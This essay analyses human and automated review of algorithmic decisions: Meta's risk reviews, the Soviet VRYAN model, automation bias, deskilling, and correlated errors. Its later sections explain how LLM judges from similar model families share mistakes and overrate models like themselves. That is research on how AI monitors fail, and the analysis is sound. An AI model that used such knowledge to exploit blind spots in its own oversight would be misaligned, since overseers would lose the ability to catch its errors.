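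In March 2026, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the goal was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". He makes a reasonable case. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and has hundreds of data protection laws to follow, and its experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Software can also check a product while engineers are still writing the code, when problems are easier to fix.

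Protti says that in most cases AI does a "first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy. He doesn't say whether they check every case or a sample, which makes a large difference. Suppose Meta does 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them, and one in 200 of the automated reviews hides a serious problem. That makes 135 problems among 27,000 reviews, and experts who check a random 2% will come across about three of them. Protti writes of earlier detection and "dramatically better outcomes", but he gives no error rates and cites no outside audit. Other facts remain unverified, including how many reviews now go ahead without a person, how often experts disagree with the AI and how often product teams ask for a manual review.

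### The Soviet RYAN programme

In the 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, used a computer model to assess whether the country was becoming weak enough to tempt the United States into a surprise nuclear attack. It called the model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and historians usually call the wider search for warning signs RYAN. Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government partly declassified in 2015.

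The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 but would have liked 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A unit of about 200 people entered new data, and the KGB sent monthly reports to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

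The database contained more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to the board, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The score measured only relative strength. It was a warning of war only if one accepted the KGB analysts' premise that a United States with decisive superiority might well attack. The 200 employees could update the figures for the Soviet budget or currency reserves, but those updates would not have tested that premise.

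In 1981 the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, made collecting signs of a coming nuclear attack the service's top priority. Some officers abroad thought headquarters had set the requirements too hastily. Officers had to look for signs such as movements of money and gold on Wall Street and movements of high-grade jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983 the KGB's offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing.

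None of the political officers who worked on these reports in London believed an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The office still sent alarmist reports on the West's military preparations to satisfy headquarters, and the two officers thought these reports might be partly to blame for Moscow's fears. The rules allowed an officer to report that he had found nothing, but doing so still treated Moscow's question as sensible, and the report had no place to dispute it. The board did not know what the individual data elements were, so it is impossible to trace an alarmist report from London into the computer's score.

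It is also uncertain how much the leaders relied on the model. The board thought the leaders' reliance on it was probably a major factor in their fear of a surprise attack, and suggested that a scientific-looking score would have appealed to a Politburo made up mostly of trained engineers. But the board wrote that the model's influence on Politburo thinking was "not clear", and it found no evidence of contingency plans based on the score or of a link to military plans.

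Whether Soviet leaders really feared war is disputed. In 1984 US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings were propaganda. Fischer concluded in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study of the alert, that the war scare was real. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, says it was both real and propaganda. Russian archives that might settle the matter remain closed, according to The National Interest's *Russia And America Barely Avoided An Horrific Nuclear War In 1983*.

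### Who could say that the system itself was wrong?

In Australia, some of the staff who supplied the system's inputs knew it was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 about the debts that averaging would raise. In 2017 she told the department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", a line a minister quoted years later in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. The Canberra Times reported that she retired that July with her warnings unheeded.

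Taylor and the two officers in London found the fault and reported it, but neither a help desk nor the head of a KGB office could change the system. The people who could change it had asked for other things, savings at DHS and warning signs in Moscow. By the test in the first section, the staff found the error, but the share of such errors that led to a change was zero.

Australia also had lawyers, an Ombudsman and a tribunal, and the Australian Government has since said that such checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. The departments could leave legal advice in draft, influence the Ombudsman's report or settle tribunal cases one at a time. They had much less control over the court, because a recipient could sue without anyone's permission and the government would have to obey the ruling. A KGB officer who thought the programme misguided could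 complain only to the service that ran it.

At Meta, the obvious people to scrutinize the system are the specialists who write its rules. They have the expertise, but they will normally see only the cases that the system flags or a product team sends them, so they depend on audits to learn about the rest. Current and former employees told NPR that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, requires the company to review its products for privacy, which gives at least one outside body an interest in how the reviews work. Engineers can ask for a manual review of their own project, but that delays their launch and doesn't fix a bad rule that other teams also use. Protti writes that people "remain the architects" of the system, but he does not say whether a specialist who finds a bad rule can have it changed, or hold up a launch in the meantime, when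 the product team objects.

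## How people review a model's score: deference, override and lost skill

At DHS and Meta, most of the people in the process never judged the system's output. Many institutions, however, keep a reviewer who sees the score, reads the rest of the case and may override the model. Research has found that these reviewers often follow incorrect scores but also often override correct ones.

### From score to decision

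Suppose a bank refuses small-business loans when the probability of default is above 6%. If a loan officer read a bakery's file without the model's score, she would put the probability at 10%, because the shop's lease runs out next year. The model has no data on leases and gives 3%. If the officer sees the 3% first, she may settle on 5% and approve the loan. Psychologists call this effect, where the first number a person sees pulls later estimates towards it, anchoring.

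It is reasonable for her to move towards the score, and she should move a long way if the model usually predicts better than she does. The mistake is to give too little weight to the lease, which she knows about but the score doesn't reflect.

Experienced clinicians also deferred more to an AI system's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, according to research described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. This anchoring effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model.

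A score can also change what the officer looks for. With 3% in mind, she may notice the bakery's steady sales and long trading history and treat the lease as a detail. She finds plenty of support for the score, but she could have found support for 10% in the same file. If she is busy, she may not check at all. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their review as attributing over-reliance on automated advice to how people divide their attention, with people especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload was high.

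Disagreeing with the score also carries a personal risk for the officer. Suppose she still thinks there is a 70% chance that the score is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, she must explain herself to her manager, which we can count as 10 units of trouble. If she follows a wrong score, colleagues will mostly blame the model, so we can count that as 2 units.

expected trouble from overriding = 0.3 × 10 = 3

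expected trouble from following = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

A reviewer may follow a score even though she thinks it is probably wrong, but some jobs encourage people to override the model instead. A judge, for example, has a reason to override recommendations to release defendants. If a released defendant commits a crime, the newspapers will print the judge's name, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody can show that release would have been safe.

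Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It includes both acting on bad advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An officer who follows a wrong score when she has no other evidence has made an error, but she hasn't shown automation bias.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

In their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested deference in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious price for the ball is 10 cents, but the right price is 5 cents.

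In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and an obvious but wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with ChatGPT got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. When people consulted ChatGPT and received a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with access to ChatGPT were also more confident in their answers (an average of 77%, against 65%), and their confidence was not significantly lower if they had received more wrong answers.

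Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Hatmi (2026), in the student prize essay *The Flattening*, applies the 79.8% from one experiment to all 1,372 participants, but the figure across the three experiments was 73.2%.

Either percentage overstates how often the assistant misled anyone. The faulty answer was the one people tend to give without help, so some of those who "followed" it would have submitted it anyway. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points. Participants consulted the assistant on only 52.8% of the faulty puzzles. If it made no difference when they left it alone, the fall on the puzzles where they did consult it was:

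14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 percentage points

On that estimate, in about a quarter of the consultations that produced a wrong answer, the participant would otherwise have answered correctly. That is still a large effect, given that participants were free to ignore the advice.

The experiment also supports using the assistant, because the average score was about 51% with it and 45.8% without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. However, when the assistant was wrong, people did worse with it than without it, and those are the cases a reviewer is there for.

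Incentives and feedback together reduced deference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. A loan officer could be paid for accuracy but could not get such quick feedback, because defaults take long to appear.

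The participants solved artificial puzzles in one sitting and had no case file to check the assistant's answer against. The experiments therefore can't show how a professional treats a model she has used for years, or whether better evidence would have made people more willing to disagree. Hatmi cites a study closer to ordinary work, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to some of 758 management consultants. The quality of their work rose by 40% on tasks that suited the AI. On a task chosen because the AI handled it badly, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

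### Doctors given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary.

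Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the loss on those three may have been about 28 points if scores on the other three were unaffected.

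Doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors with good advice, but no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A doctor who ignored every wrong recommendation might still have scored below the control group, whose members had correct advice on all six cases. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm done by bad advice with the missing benefit of good advice. The trial was also small and used written cases, with no patients at risk.

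Other trials suggest that explanations are weak protection against a model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations.

In everyday use, a model will usually be wrong much less than half the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined samples with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 32 observations (0.6%), the pathologist was less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

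share of cases harmed = share of wrong predictions × share of those that mislead the reviewer

The second share was about 10%, with 12 cases of harm from 120 wrong predictions. These pathologists seem to have resisted bad advice much better than the puzzle-solvers, perhaps because they had the sample in front of them. But harm was rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong. If the model began to fail on a quarter of cases and 10% of its errors still misled the pathologists, harm would rise from 0.2% of cases to 2.5%.

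### Practice and lost skill

A reviewer who wants to disagree with a model must also be able to judge the case without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the practice this ability depends on. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automate the routine work and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operators then get little practice, yet must step in when something unusual is happening and the job is hardest. Very reliable systems make this worse because they give operators the least practice.

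The same could happen to a loan officer. Suppose she used to approve 400 loans a year and 4% of them defaulted. She saw 16 defaults a year and could reread each file to look for what she had missed. If the bank now uses the score to decide all but 20 borderline loans, she might see one or two defaults a year, even if those loans are twice as risky. She has the same job title and the same power to override the score, but far fewer defaults to learn from.

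Direct evidence on lost skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. It analysed only examinations done without AI. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

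In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

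Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (counting those done with and without AI), and that the extra workload might explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were looking less carefully because they had got used to having help.

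*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome was the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than the share in which they found an adenoma. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the study could have missed a modest change.

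Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the tool is gone. Even so, staff at a bank or hospital that uses a model every day would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, and might lose the skill they need to notice the one case in which the model is wrong.

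Beginners may even gain skill from working with an automated tool. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six endoscopists and concluded that AI-assisted training improved the quality of their later work. A detection tool may be a good teacher because it marks a spot that the trainee can then examine, whereas a credit score is a number that may not show the officer what to look at.

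### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who often did notice that something was wrong. The screeners decide whether to send a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. In 2016 the county gave them a model that uses government records about the family to rate each report from 1 to 20.

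A technical fault made the system miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so the screeners sometimes saw a wrong score. The researchers could calculate the correct score and compare it with the screeners' decision. After the screeners began using the tool, their decisions moved towards the scores. But they were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

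The screeners knew what the caller had alleged, which the model did not use. They could also look up the family's past contacts with the county themselves. If a caller described a serious injury and the score was 4, the screener had good reason to doubt the score without knowing anything about the software. Shaw and Nave's participants had only their own reasoning to compare with the assistant's answer.

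The screeners were handling real families' cases, so this is better evidence about professional practice than any puzzle. But the researchers did not assign the errors at random, and they could not observe the screeners' reasoning. Some screeners may have judged the allegation on its merits and never noticed that the score was odd. Screeners were also only less likely to follow wrong scores, so many wrong scores could still have affected decisions. Each override protected one family, while the faulty inputs kept producing wrong scores for others.

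### The accuracy case for fewer overrides

A reviewer who resists wrong scores may also resist right ones, and a large body of research suggests that overrides often do more harm than good. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on how one counts, while the professionals were clearly better in at most 16%.

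A formula has the advantage of consistency, since it always produces the same result from the same facts and doesn't give extra weight to a vivid detail or a firm handshake. A professional may know which facts matter and still combine them less accurately than simple arithmetic would.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But people find exceptions like this too often. The expiring lease in the bakery's file might justify overruling the formula, or the landlord might renew it as he has every time before.

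Suppose a model is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. A reviewer who overrides a wrong output gains one correct decision, and one who overrides a right output loses one. To improve on the model's 85 correct decisions, the reviewer has to be right in more than half of the overrides.

change in correct decisions = overrides of wrong outputs − overrides of right outputs

Suppose a model decides 100 cases with 85% accuracy and an officer overrides 20 of its decisions. If she chose them at random, she would on average correct three errors and reverse 17 correct decisions, so accuracy would fall to 71%. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the model is wrong half the time, compared with 15% overall. A reviewer can therefore be much better than chance at spotting errors and still lower accuracy. If the model were wrong in 40% of the cases she picked, she would correct eight errors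 and introduce 12.

This calculation counts every error equally. If a missed case of abuse does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, a screener's overrides could do more good than harm even if most of them are mistaken, as long as they send more reports for investigation.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how well US bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated these missing outcomes using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released many more people than others. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

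The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to striking events. So the study supports removing discretion from most of these judges and leaving it with a few, provided that a court can tell which ones do better than the algorithm. The court would need to follow up its decisions to find out, since every judge who overrides the algorithm presumably thinks there is a good reason.

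*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

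Later medical studies have mostly had similar results. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials of doctors with language models, published between 2024 and 2026. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although it did very well alone. In the later two, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but still did not reliably beat AI alone.

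Trials based on written cases overstate how well the AI would perform alone. Someone has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them out, and a hospital would still need a person to do that. These trials are also poor tests of the broken-leg situation, because the doctor and the AI read the same description. A loan officer who has visited the bakery, or a screener who has spoken to the caller, may have more to add than the doctors in these trials.

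Evidence that people override models is consistent with evidence that they defer to them, because the same officer can reject a good score out of professional pride and accept a bad one that looks ordinary. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

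### Overriding a score and testing a model

The research suggests that users should usually leave a model's individual outputs alone if the model is more accurate than they are and they have no useful information that it lacks. This is not a reason for a bank to end human scrutiny of its models. Angelova and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues compared decisions made with a given model, and did not measure what happens when someone finds a fault in the model and has it corrected.

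The small-business score from the first section put the default rate far too low, but it may still rank applicants by risk better than any loan officer. If so, the bank would choose better between applicants if it banned overrides, though it would still underestimate its losses. A validator could correct that estimate without reassessing individual applications.

The argument that models are more accurate than people itself depends on testing. Angelova and colleagues could conclude that the algorithm beat most judges only because they did outcomes analysis, checking its recommendations against evidence of what defendants did after release. Their result applies to the courts and years they studied. A bank that cites such research to justify automating its own decisions is relying on other people's test of a different model.

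Banning overrides also makes the remaining testing more important. At the hotline, screeners stopped some of the wrong scores from affecting families. If the county had let the model decide alone, every miscalculated score would have determined a decision until someone found the fault. Validators would also have lost the clues they get from clusters of overrides. A bank could keep those clues and still avoid bad overrides by letting officers record their disagreement with a score but not change the decision. Someone would then have to compare those objections with the loans that later defaulted.

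## Why a second review can miss the same errors

Institutions often add a second check to a model's output. A hospital might run another AI system over the same scans, or a bank might have an outside firm rescore its loans. The second check is useful if it catches errors the first one missed, and its overall accuracy does not show whether it will. Two reviewers' errors are correlated if they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

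### How many cases both miss

Suppose a model misses a share p of dangerous cases, meaning that it rates them as safe, and a reviewer misses a share q. The share that both miss is:

missed by both = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term, pq, is the overlap expected by chance. The second adds the effect of r, the correlation between the model's misses and the reviewer's, which is zero if the misses are unrelated. The formula rearranges the standard definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes.

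If the model misses 5% and the reviewer misses 10%, pq is 0.005 and the square root is about 0.065. For 10,000 dangerous cases, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Missed by both | Model's misses that the reviewer catches | Cases on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 8,600 |
| 0.2 | 181 | 319 | 8,862 |
| 0.5 | 377 | 123 | 9,254 |

The model misses 500 cases and the reviewer misses 1,000 in every row, so each one's accuracy record is the same from row to row. With these miss rates, the highest possible r is about 0.69. At that value, the reviewer catches none of the model's misses but still has a 90% detection rate.

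Finding r requires comparing the model's misses with the reviewer's, case by case. This is hard in ordinary use because when both call a case safe, nobody has a reason to look at it again. The last column shows a further problem. A manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality will prefer the reviewer with r = 0.5, who agrees with the model most often and catches the fewest of its mistakes.

An institution can estimate r by separately giving both parties cases whose true answers it already knows. With 200 known dangerous cases, it should expect one joint miss if r is 0 and seven or eight if r is 0.5. That many cases are enough to detect a large r, but measuring a small one would take more.

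### Where shared errors come from

Shared data is the simplest cause. The developers of the small-business score in the first section counted renegotiated loans as repaid. A second team that fits a different formula to the same records will also underestimate defaults, and the two results will seem to confirm each other.

Reviewers may also share an assumption, as UBS's risk controllers did when they relied on ratings whose models did not allow for a nationwide fall in house prices. They may also share a supplier, since two products with different names can contain the same purchased data or underlying model. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may not give a bank the code, data or method behind what they sell. A bank that uses two such products may then be unable to tell how much they have in common.

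Finally, the reviewer may have seen the model's answer and been anchored by it, like the loan officer who assessed the bakery. Hiding the answer until the reviewer has written down her own would prevent this, but it wouldn't help if both answers were based on the same faulty records.

Even without any of these links, two reviewers can miss the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone. The classic evidence comes from software.

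### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have long tried to protect critical systems from programming errors by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs, a method called N-version programming. Airbus used two versions in the flap controls of its A310 aircraft, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million.

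In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

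Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

One pair of programs shows how misleading accuracy can be. A program from Virginia failed 323 times. A program from Irvine failed 936 times, which is still less than once in 1,000 tests, and those failures included all 323 of the Virginia program's. Judged by its accuracy, the Irvine program would have looked like an excellent check on the other one, but it was wrong every time the Virginia program was wrong. (Comparing the outputs could still have revealed a problem if the two were wrong in different ways.)

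About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Several programmers, for instance, forgot one of the possible arrangements when writing a test for whether three points lay on a straight line. The researchers blamed the shared faults they described on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, not on the specification. The program by the student with the most experience of such systems also shared several faults with others.

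These programs were small, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

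### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

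Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

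This measure differs from r, which reflects whether two models are wrong on the same cases but not whether their answers match. Both matter to an institution. If the reviewer is wrong in a different way from the model, someone can at least investigate the disagreement, but an identical wrong answer looks like confirmation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree a lot simply because they are both right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they have gone half of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

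(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The researchers' own measure, CAPA, refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity). Part of this correlation arose because better models deserved better marks, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves. This happens because a judge marks a wrong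 answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The problem matters especially when a developer picks a judge from the same family as the model under test.

Goel and colleagues could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they did not establish what causes it. The models in both 2025 papers are also now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each of these three picked the better of two responses in 91–93% of 400 pairs where the right choice was known, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two such judges are each wrong on 8% of cases, the formula from the start of this section gives a joint error rate of 4.8%, so the second judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors.

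Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, those from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. A group of ten judges built from five smaller, publicly downloadable models had a much lower correlation, about 0.2, but those judges were right only 63% of the time.

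Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth:

equivalent independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The panel had nine models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

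Kohli's questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. A third of the questions came from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the 51 shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty.

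Error correlations vary a lot between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, rather than from shared faults. Contrary to the general pattern, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of its two best models, Claude and Gemini, over 62 tasks, and an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. An institution therefore has to measure the correlation on its own cases rather than take it from another study.

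### Many institutions using one model

If one bank or employer wrongly rejects a person, they can normally apply to another, which amounts to a second review. But if every institution uses the same model, the second will give the same answer as the first.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can all end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

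Here is an invented case that follows their model. Two firms each want to hire one person from three applicants, of whom one is excellent and the other two would add almost nothing. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available. A firm's own recruiter puts the excellent applicant first 57% of the time, and an algorithm that both firms can buy does so 61% of the time. Under one of the ranking formulas in the paper, the chances of hiring her are:

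| What the firms use | Chance of hiring the excellent applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 44.2% each |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 46.5% with the algorithm, 43.0% without |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.9% each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then has a 43.9% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance is lower because neither firm hires her if the algorithm ranks her last. With separate recruiters, the firm that chooses second assesses the remaining applicants independently and could still hire her.

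The theorem covers two firms that make one hire each, and it assumes that applicants accept any offer. The recruiters must be equally accurate and make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top name on either list must on average be better than the second name on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves more good applicants available. The proof shows that harm occurs at some level of accuracy above the recruiters', but if the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from using it.

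The known losses are mostly small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, total quality falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard ranking formula, sharing the algorithm has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the total loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Lending also differs from these models, since a bank can approve thousands of borrowers rather than competing for a single one.

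A small loss in total quality can still be serious for the people who are shut out. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole 20%.

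Shared errors also make bad periods worse without changing the average. Suppose 200 employees each make one decision a month and have a 10% chance of getting it wrong, which makes 20 errors a month on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly total is about 4. If the errors of every pair of employees have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they all consult the same AI system, the standard deviation is about 27. Many months will then have few errors, but occasionally a month will have 60 or 80.

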